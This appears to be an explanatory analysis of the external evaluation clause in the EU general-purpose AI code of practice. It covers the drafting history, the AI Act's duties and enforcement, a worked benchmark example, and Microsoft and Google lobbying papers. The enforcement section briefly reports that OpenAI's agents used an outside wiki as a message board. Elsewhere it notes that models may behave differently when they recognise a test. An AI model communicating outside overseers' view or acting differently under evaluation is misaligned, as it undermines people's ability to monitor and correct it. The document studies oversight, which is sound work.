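# Developer lobbying and signing decisions on external evaluation in the EU general-purpose AI code of practice

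## What the AI Act requires and what signing the code means

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding tools and AI agents. It is based on the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. A company that signs agrees to follow the code's measures and can then cite them when the Commission asks how it complies with the Act.

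One of those measures calls for developers of the most capable models to have people independent of the company test a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed one of the three chapters, and Meta refused to sign. The practical effect of each choice depends on the Act itself, which is less specific than the code about outside testing.

### Which models count as having systemic risk

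The Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Under Article 53, every provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds further duties for providers of models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

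According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can enter the upper tier in two ways. First, its capabilities can match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Second, the Commission can designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, uses a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations to decide whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose.

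Providers must notify the European Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, and the Commission applies this to open-source models too. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the Act exempts freely licensed models from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. This matters for a company like Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download.

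### What Article 55 requires, and who does the testing

Article 55 contains four duties. A provider must evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted from RGPD's online copy, *Article 55*). This must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm or get around its safeguards, and the provider must document it. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents without undue delay, and it must protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

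Those duties don't specify who does the testing. The guidance on this is in recital 114. Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. The text in the European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", with adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

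Because of that "or", a provider that tests its models thoroughly with its own staff can fairly argue that it meets the Act. Two provisions support the opposite view, but neither makes external evaluation mandatory. Article 55 ties evaluation to the state of the art, so if the leading developers routinely bring in outside testers, a company that never does so will find it harder to defend its practice. Article 56, the legal basis for codes of practice (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*), directs the AI Office to aim for codes that cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. On a generous reading, this leaves room for a code to go further than the Act. The external evaluation clause requires more than the Act's text does, and rejecting the clause does not in itself break the law.

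### How the experts drafted the code

Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice, and it required a code for general-purpose models to be ready by 2 May 2025. If a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules through a binding implementing act. A developer that hoped the drafting would collapse therefore risked getting compulsory rules instead of a voluntary code.

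Thirteen independent experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should manage it internally. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. Model providers also had workshops with the drafters that other participants could not attend.

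The experts released a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December 2024 and a third on 11 March 2025. The final text came on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

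The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three separately authored chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and apply to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to the few companies with models in the upper tier. The external evaluation clause is in an appendix to that chapter, so most signatories will never have to apply it. A provider with no such model may still sign the chapter, but the Commission expects it to name the models it will cover.

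### What a signature does

Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, signs the code by completing a form and sending it to the AI Office. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign an updated version.

In return, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, and it speaks of "increased trust" in companies that are open about their measures. It also said that a signatory that had not implemented everything immediately after signing would not necessarily be considered to have broken its commitments, and that the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith. A company may leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of the code for the duties that chapter covers,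 as xAI does for transparency and copyright.

Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but a code gives them less legal protection than a standard would. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body develops at the Commission's request. A provider that meets one gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator has to treat it as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. Following a code does not create this presumption. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council described codes as having "limited legal effect" in recital 41 of their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

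A signatory that follows the external evaluation clause to the letter has good evidence of compliance, which the regulator has promised to look at first. The AI Office could still conclude that the company's evaluation fell short of Article 55. Breaking a commitment in the code is not automatically a breach of the Act, because the fines are for violating the Act's own obligations. If the Commission decides to impose a fine, however, the Act requires it to take the provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

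### What a refusal does

A company that does not sign the code still has every duty in Article 55. The article requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Under the Commission's guidance on signing, the company also has to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this through a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the code.

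This means that even companies that rejected the code are measured against it. If a non-signatory tests its most capable model only in-house, a gap analysis would show that it used no outside evaluators, and the company would have to explain why its internal testing is good enough. Recital 114 helps the company make that argument, whereas a signatory can simply show that it followed the clause.

The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, and for access to evaluate their models, throughout a model's life. It says it will know less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail. The extra requests are not automatic, but a company that refuses the code because it dislikes outside testing could end up with more of it from the Commission.

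### When the duties and the penalties apply

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission had no power to investigate, order corrections or impose fines, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It gained those powers on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers replace their flagship models so often that this later deadline now mostly benefits older models.

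Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes the Commission's powers under the Act. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, or have others do so, and to demand the access this requires. Under Article 93 it can order a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

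Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, even if the provider's safety work is sound.

Article 92 is the closest thing in the Act to compulsory external evaluation. The code requires the provider to look for an independent evaluator before it releases a model, unless an exemption applies, whereas Article 92 lets the AI Office decide whether to evaluate. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that this power extends to models before release, but the Act does not make a successful evaluation a condition of release. If the AI Office lacks the staff to use the power, the provider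 can release the model with whatever testing it chose to do.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the Act's application. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's new powers began. The Omnibus is best known for postponing the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not apply to general-purpose models, for which the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the enforcement powers, the fines and the 2027 date for older models are unchanged.

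It did change the status of codes. The Commission could previously raise a code's standing by approving it through an implementing act. The legislators removed that power on the grounds that a document with such limited legal effect did not need formal approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. Under Article 56, it can still write common rules if a code proves inadequate.

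The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, with some exceptions, and of AI inside very large online platforms. For these products, the AI Office can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers do not directly overlap with the external evaluation clause, which concerns models rather than products. But the same office now supervises both the models and the products of a company such as Meta, which runs its own models inside its own social networks.

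### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office started with a small staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) counted 38 officials in the enforcement team that the EU presented on 31 July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on model testing and other matters.

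The AI Office's first formal requests for information went out on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request.

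The Commission sharpened its language in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an outside wiki as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report, which is one of the Article 55 duties, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Both companies had signed the code in full, so signing evidently does not prevent public bodies from running their own tests.

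On 2 December 2026, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, discussed lessons from the August requests. By Mätzler's account, the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the code by then or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way.

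## How the external evaluation clause changed across the drafts

The drafters rewrote the external evaluation clause in every round. In November 2024 it was two sentences long and had no exemptions. By July 2025 it had become an appendix with two exemptions and terms for the evaluators, and it depended on tests and definitions elsewhere in the safety and security chapter. The table compares the four versions.

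| | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final text, 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Sub-Measure 17.1 | Measure 16.1 | Commitment II.11 | Appendix 3.5 |
| Operative words | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | "having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" | "obtaining independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" |
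| What needs testing | Every model with systemic risk | Only risks that meet one of two conditions | Every model with systemic risk, unless exempt | Each systemic risk of each model, unless exempt |
| When | Before deployment | Before release on the EU market | Before release on the EU market | Before release, and again when the provider has to redo its full risk assessment |
| By whom | "Such as" the AI Office and third-party evaluators | The AI Office, or assessors who have its recognition or meet four criteria | Independent external assessors | Qualified people or bodies that do not depend on the provider |
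| Access | No terms | "Sufficient" access, information, time and resources | No terms in the commitment itself | Same standard as for in-house teams, with 20 business days as a guide |
| Way out | None | Evidence of no added risk, plus in-house expertise; or no qualified assessor found | The model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" | A similarly safe or safer model; or no qualified evaluator found |

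### The first draft

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) covered external evaluation in Measure 17, which committed signatories to enable independent expert assessment throughout a model's life "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". Under Sub-Measure 17.1, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" to assess the risks more accurately and give outsiders some assurance. The experts could also review evidence that the company had collected itself.

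Read literally, this applied to every model with systemic risk. The Decoder noted in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* that the AI Act did not yet provide for such audits. But the text committed companies to little, because it set no minimum for the evaluators' time or access and did not define "independent". It mentioned the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" only as examples, so neither had to take part. A company could have hired a consultancy for a few days and argued that this was "sufficient".

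The drafters listed these gaps as open questions under the clause. They asked when testing before deployment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", who would count as an appropriate evaluator, and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". They were considering exemptions from the start, so the lack of exemptions in the first draft is weak evidence that anyone had settled on a strict rule.

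### The second draft

The same experts released *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) five weeks later. Measure 16.1 replaced the two sentences of Sub-Measure 17.1 with about a page of text and a decision tree. A provider now had to bring in outside assessors for a particular risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. It also had to do so if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment required sensitive national security information.

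A provider with a competent in-house team could therefore do all the testing itself, as long as similar models were already on sale. The second draft defined "similar models" as ones that match so closely in architecture, training, capabilities and safeguards that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would expect a very similar risk profile. A provider in doubt could ask the AI Office. Providers could also use a competitor's model for the comparison, since nothing limited them to their own.

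Under a second exception, a provider that needed outside assessors but found no qualified ones after "a good faith effort" could rely on its own assessment and justify this in its Model Report, the safety report that goes to the AI Office. The draft included an instruction to start looking early but set no minimum length for the search.

Measure 16.1 was also the first version to set out who could do external assessments and on what terms. Assessors needed expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, adequate information security and "sufficient levels of independence from the provider". If the AI Office had recognised an assessor in advance, the provider did not have to justify its choice. Providers had to give assessors enough access, information, time and resources, and let them report their results independently. They could not keep records of the assessors' experiments or retaliate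 against them, for example by cutting off access. The assessments went into the Model Report. A provider that disagreed with an assessment had to say so in the report, but could still release the model.

According to the drafters, some participants had asked for a stricter clause than the first draft's and others for a voluntary one. The revised clause partly met both requests by requiring external evaluation in much narrower circumstances and giving assessors much better terms.

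### The third draft

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same experts, made external assessment the default. In Commitment II.11, signatories committed to "obtaining independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", before placing a model on the market, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Measure II.11.1, in a separate document, set the conditions for that exemption, and Measure II.11.2 covered assessment after release.

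The reversal was partly a matter of form, because the second draft also required a provider to have evidence to avoid outside assessment. The wording of the exemption changed more. Under Measure 16.1, a provider could argue that other companies had already released something equally risky, whereas "sufficiently safe" in the commitment refers to the model itself.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, saw the change as a tightening and welcomed improvements that "make it harder for providers to self-exclude" from independent assessment. Its praise for this clause carries more weight because it was otherwise critical. It described the code's safeguards as "considerably diluted" since the first draft, citing a narrower range of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers.

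During the last drafting round, the think tank interface proposed going further and making third-party assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final text gives a four-week search as an example of adequate effort, but it also exempts models that resemble an earlier one.

### The basic duty in the final text

Appendix 3.5 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) opens with the words "In addition to internal model evaluations". Unless an exemption applies, signatories therefore need external testing as well as their own, whereas recital 114 allows companies to choose between the two.

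The external evaluation duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so the same model might need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must add any others its own review identifies.

The evaluations are part of a full risk assessment that the company must complete before it places the model on the EU market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to think its safety case no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also do so at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. It can reuse the parts of the earlier assessment that are still valid.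 Appendix 3 does not cover the lighter tests done during training, so the company can run those without outside evaluators.

### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

To use this exemption, a company compares its new model with a "safe reference model". Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for the reference:

- It was on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
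- The company has enough insight into its design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models, and for other models if the company has all the information it would need to assess them fully, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces).
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the code. This concession was generous when the code came out, but it helps developers much less in late 2026 because a new frontier model will usually outscore anything that old.

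The new model must then meet three conditions in Appendix 2.2, again for each risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", meaning tests that are quick to run, must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Finally, the company must know of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and have no other reason to think the risk has grown.

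Under Appendix 2.2, a company applying the benchmark test may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that add no material risk, but it must build in a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in what it knows about the reference model. The glossary adds that such comparisons are between single versions of each model, so a company should not combine the highest scores of several versions into one reference.

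The company makes this judgement itself and does not need approval for it before release. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that it is dangerous, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped, and the newer model can stay on the market during that time. Appendix 2 also does not expressly stop a company from using a model that relied on the exemption as the reference for its successor. A series of small increases could then add up to a large one, although the AI Office could object that there were reasonable grounds for concern.

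### The exemption when no evaluator can be found

The other exemption lets a company go ahead without outside evaluators if it fails to appoint qualified ones "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying those it has identified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

A company that uses this exemption must account for the extra uncertainty of having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues do not quantify this uncertainty.

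### Who counts as an independent external evaluator

The glossary defines "independent external" as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, protected by contractual safeguards and conflict of interest policies.

The definition sets no limit on fees. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer would presumably not qualify, and one with many clients presumably would, but cases in between are open to argument.

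Appendix 3.5 adds that evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of running model evaluations and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect commercially confidential information if their work requires access to it. This is a reasonable condition, but the code does not limit what a company can put in a confidentiality agreement. If an evaluator refuses to sign an unusually restrictive agreement, the company could argue that the evaluator isn't qualified, and then that it could not find a qualified one.

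### What evaluators receive and what the company must report

Outside evaluators work under the same resource rules as the company's own teams, set out in Appendix 3.4. Where appropriate, they get access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. The evaluators also receive relevant information, such as earlier test results, and enough computing power and engineering support. Samwald and colleagues suggest giving them at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission, and it may run background checks on people with access to the parameters of an unreleased model.

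Measures 7.2 to 7.4 require the company to account for all this in its Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the company explains its decision to release the model, including whether and how the evaluators' input affected it. Under Measure 7.3, it describes the access and resources it provided, or arranges for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. If it relied on a similarly safe or safer model, it must justify that comparison here.

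Measure 7.4 requires a company that used evaluators to explain why it chose them and to include any available reports, as far as confidentiality and the evaluators' control over publication allow. A company that used none must show which exemption applied.

The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must contain the Measure 7.2 information but can leave out the Measure 7.4 information, which includes the company's reasons for using no outside evaluator. The AI Office might wait three weeks after release for those reasons. The public may never see them, because companies do not have to publish even a summary of the report for a similarly safe or safer model.

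### A worked example

Suppose a provider wants to release a new model and compares its cyber offence risk with that of its previous model, which has been through the full assessment and qualifies as a safe reference model. The provider uses two benchmarks. One measures how many software vulnerabilities a model finds, and the other measures how often it breaks into a simulated network. Scores from repeated runs of the same model differ by about one percentage point. The numbers are invented.

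| | Vulnerability benchmark | Network benchmark | External evaluation for cyber offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 61% | 48% | – |
| New model, level | 61% | 47% | No, if it passes the other two tests |
| New model, slightly above | 64% | 48% | Yes, unless the provider can show that the gain adds no material risk |
| New model, well above | 83% | 70% | Yes |

When the two models' scores are the same, they satisfy the benchmark test, but the provider still has to consider the other two. If the new model can work unattended for several days and the old one could not, that might create a new way to carry out an attack. If it does, the exemption does not apply. If there is no such difference, the provider can skip outside evaluators for cyber offence and explain why in the Model Report.

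The slightly higher scores are hard to judge. The basic test requires every score to be level or lower, and a three-point gain on one benchmark is more than noise, so the model fails. The provider can still argue that the increase is minor, for example by showing that the extra vulnerabilities are simple ones that free tools already find. If they include serious flaws in widely used software, that argument fails and the provider needs outside evaluators. The provider decides first, and the AI Office can challenge the decision later.

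With scores of 83% and 70%, the exemption is clearly unavailable, so the provider must look for outside evaluators and give them adequate time. A 20-day public call followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, so a provider that starts looking only when the model is finished faces a long delay. If the new model is no more dangerous than the old one in biology, the provider needs evaluators only for cyber offence.

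Now suppose the provider runs the call and no qualified evaluator accepts. The provider's safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release if a model's estimated score on the vulnerability benchmark reaches 90%. The provider measured 83% and normally adds five points in case its tests understate the model's ability, for an estimate of 88%. Since no outsider checked the result, it has to allow for more uncertainty. If it adds three more points, the estimate is 91%, and it must strengthen the safeguards and reassess the model before release. If it adds one more point, the estimate is 89%, and it can release the model immediately. A signatory could choose either margin but would have to defend its choice to the AI Office.

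### Access after release

From the start, the drafters treated testing after deployment as a separate duty. Under Sub-Measure 17.2 of the first draft, signatories would "enable meaningful independent testing" after deployment, as appropriate. This could include access for researchers and assurances that the company would not retaliate against them.

Measure 16.2 of the second draft committed companies to a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. It also required companies with closed models to facilitate "secure and non-restrictive access" to the released versions of those models. The draft proposed two performance indicators: access within 30 days of a formal request, and freedom to publish after a 60-day notice period. The drafters dropped all such indicators from the third draft, which committed companies to facilitating "exploratory independent external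 assessments".

The final version is in Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release. Signatories must give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to:

- the most capable released version of the model with regard to the risk
- that version's written reasoning, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and its reasoning if available

Companies can provide model access through an online interface, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the parameters for download. They choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. They may use evaluation results only to assess and reduce risk, and may not train their models on evaluators' tests without permission.

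Measure 3.5 also bars companies from legal or technical retaliation against evaluators. To keep this protection, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can delay publication for up to 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, and longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

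The exemption for similarly safe or safer models also applies here, but the one for companies that can't find an evaluator does not. So a company that released a much stronger model without outside testing would still have to give evaluators access to it afterwards.

### Where the clause became weaker, stronger or clearer

The drafters weakened the clause most between the first and second drafts, when they introduced exemptions, and they never returned to unconditional testing. The final text, however, makes it harder than the second draft did to release a more capable model without outside evaluators.

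In the worked example, suppose a competitor already sells a model in the EU that scores 84% on the vulnerability benchmark. Under the second draft, the provider of the 83% model could have argued that its model added no risk to the market and, if its own team was competent, tested the model in-house. Under the final text, to rely on that comparison, the provider would have to know enough about the competitor's model to assess it fully, which is rarely possible with a closed model. It would more naturally compare the new model with its own previous one, which scored 61%.

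The final text is also stricter on independence, replacing "sufficient levels of independence" with "no financial, operational, or management dependence". A failed search for an external evaluator now affects the provider's risk decision, whereas before, the provider could use its own tests and give an explanation. Outside evaluation may also be needed again after release, when a company has to redo its full assessment. Measure 3.5 adds free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The wait is 30 business days, about six weeks, down from the proposed 60 days.

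Other parts became weaker. The first draft allowed outsiders to review the company's evidence and its safety framework, and the second encouraged reviews of the framework and Model Reports. The final clause, Appendix 3.5, covers only model evaluations, although these include tests of the safeguards. It no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester, as the first two drafts did. It also drops the second draft's option for the AI Office to recognise evaluators in advance, which would have reduced arguments about who is qualified.

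Evaluators who work before release also lost some protection. The second draft gave them an explicit right to report independently and a guarantee against retaliation. In the final text, the ban on retaliation applies to access after release, and the protection for work before release mainly covers evaluators' control over publishing their findings. Companies no longer have to record their disagreements with evaluators, only whether and how the evaluators' input affected their decision. The first draft required companies to send their safety reports to the AI Office before release decisions, while the final text requires them by the time of release, with a possible extension.

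Some changes only made the clause clearer. The expertise and security that evaluators need are much the same in the second draft and the final text. The 20-day call is an example of an adequate search, but a company may search in other ways. The long list of what evaluators can access is more precise than "sufficient model access", but much of it depends on what is "appropriate". The glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company cannot refuse access merely because it is inconvenient.

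## What Microsoft and Google asked for during the drafting

While the drafters were rewriting the external evaluation clause, Microsoft and Google were sending papers about the code to German officials and politicians. Germany requires lobbyists to file the main position papers they send to the federal government and parliament in a public register, the Lobbyregister. In that register, *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025) lists four Microsoft papers on the AI Act, and *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists six Google papers on the code.

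| Sent | Company | Register number | Pages | Recipient | Stage of the drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Google | SG2411120005 | 11 | Economy ministry | Before the first draft |
| 13 December 2024 | Microsoft | SG2412230019 | 4 | Economy ministry | After the first draft |
| 15 January 2025 | Google | SG2503100009 | 102 | Economy ministry | After the second draft |
| 10 February 2025 | Microsoft | SG2502120008 | 10 | Economy ministry | After the second draft |
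| 10 February 2025 | Microsoft | SG2502120009 | 2 | Economy ministry | After the second draft |
| 17 February 2025 | Google | SG2503310323 | 1 | Members of the Bundestag | After the second draft |
| 17 February 2025 | Google | SG2503310325 | 7 | Finance ministry | After the second draft |
| 17 February 2025 | Google | SG2503310326 | 2 | Finance ministry | After the second draft |
| 25 February 2025 | Google | SG2503100010 | 7 | Digital and transport ministry | After the second draft |
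| 8 April 2025 | Microsoft | SG2504080025 | 5 | Economy ministry | After the third draft |

German ministries did not draft the code, but companies had reason to lobby them because Germany has a seat on the AI Board, which had to assess the finished text alongside the Commission. The register leaves out whatever the companies told the drafters directly. It also gives little indication of the scale of the lobbying. Microsoft reported spending between €1.66 million and €1.67 million on lobbying in Germany in the year to June 2024, but that figure covers every subject and the period ends before the drafting began.

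Google sent its 11-page paper on 23 October 2024, the day of a workshop for model providers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). It sent its 102-page paper on 15 January 2025, the deadline for comments on the second draft. That deadline appears on the official feedback form in *WG 1* (2025), the response of COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain. The 102-page paper may therefore be a copy of Google's feedback to the drafters, although the register gives only its date, length and recipient.

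### What access evaluators should get

The code's second draft would have given outside evaluators enough time, engineering support, a computing budget and "non-restrictive" access to models on request. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), the shorter of its two February papers, Microsoft objected that this went far beyond current norms, which were still evolving. Under those norms, a developer gives selected assessors access before or after release, under strict guidelines and security and confidentiality restrictions.

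For models already on the market, the draft's full phrase was "secure and non-restrictive access", but Microsoft's complaint left out "secure". The complaint still had some basis, because a researcher could read "non-restrictive" as ruling out identity checks, usage limits or a confidentiality agreement.

For testing after release, Microsoft wanted the code to recognise approaches that do not depend on such access, and it named external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties. In responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it to the company privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. In a bug bounty, the company pays for valid reports.

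These methods reach far more people than a company could contract, and they are good at finding particular faults, such as a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. They are much worse at showing how dangerous a model could be. Most participants work with the public version, so they see what gets past the safeguards and not what the model could do without them. Participants also don't have to cover any particular risk, so if a bug bounty brings in no reports about biological weapons, the model may be safe or no biologist may have tried.

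Microsoft went further in April with *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which proposed a similar list for Measure II.4.11, on the resources and qualifications of in-house and outside evaluators. Microsoft wanted the measure to stop emphasising "white-box" and "grey-box" access (full or partial access to a model's internal workings) and to encourage outside contributions to the company's own tests.

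On 25 February, Google sent the digital ministry a blunter text, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025). Several unnamed model providers wrote it jointly and cautioned that it might not cover every company's views in full. Google probably supported its requests, since it submitted the paper, but they were not Google's alone. Microsoft may have been one of the other providers, since its April paper repeats a passage on discrimination almost word for word but applies it to manipulation.

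The providers called the second draft's rules on white-box, grey-box and non-restrictive access "a red line". They argued that such access could create security holes and conflict with the draft's own rules on protecting models from theft. They wanted outsiders to work only through an API, a software interface for sending requests to a model that stays on the company's servers.

The security concern is serious because a company cannot take back stolen model parameters. The concern is weaker if evaluators work on the company's premises or hardware, which the providers did not discuss. How much evaluators would lose by working only through an API depends on which version of the model they can reach. *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, describes how outsiders tested an OpenAI model before release.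 They worked through APIs, but at least one had access to a model with its safety filters off and to a "helpful-only" or base version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests.

That kind of API access is enough for serious tests of dangerous capabilities, but it would not let evaluators examine the model's internal calculations, which could help them judge whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The joint paper contains no promise of a version of the model without safeguards, so a provider could have satisfied it with the API that ordinary customers use.

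### Making external assessment optional

The second draft required outside assessors if a model might add risk to the market or the provider lacked the expertise to assess it. The providers' joint paper also proposed making outside assessment optional and encouraging it only when both conditions held and the added risk passed a threshold such as "substantial".

Microsoft made a similar request in April, after the third draft had made external assessment the default. It asked the drafters to clarify that external assessment was optional and to encourage it before release only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked sufficient expertise, and the provider could find qualified assessors. In a passage of the same paper about testing whole products, Microsoft also asked the drafters to remove the external assessment measure entirely. It may have cited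 the wrong measure number, since the rest of the passage has nothing to do with external assessors.

The table applies the second draft and the two requests to four situations, assuming that a qualified assessor is available.

| Model adds substantial risk | Provider has the expertise | Second draft | Joint paper | Microsoft, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Required | Optional | Optional |
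| Yes | No | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| No | Yes | Not required | Optional | Optional |
| No | No | Required | Optional | Optional |

The top row matters most because the companies that release the most capable models also employ the largest safety teams, so they would nearly always be in that row. Under either request, the code would not even have encouraged them to use external evaluators. It would mainly have encouraged less experienced companies with unusually powerful models, a rare combination.

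If a company already knows how to test its model for cyber offence, an outside team may add little knowledge. But supporters of the external evaluation clause also wanted someone to check the company's judgement, and a large safety team doesn't remove the need for that check.

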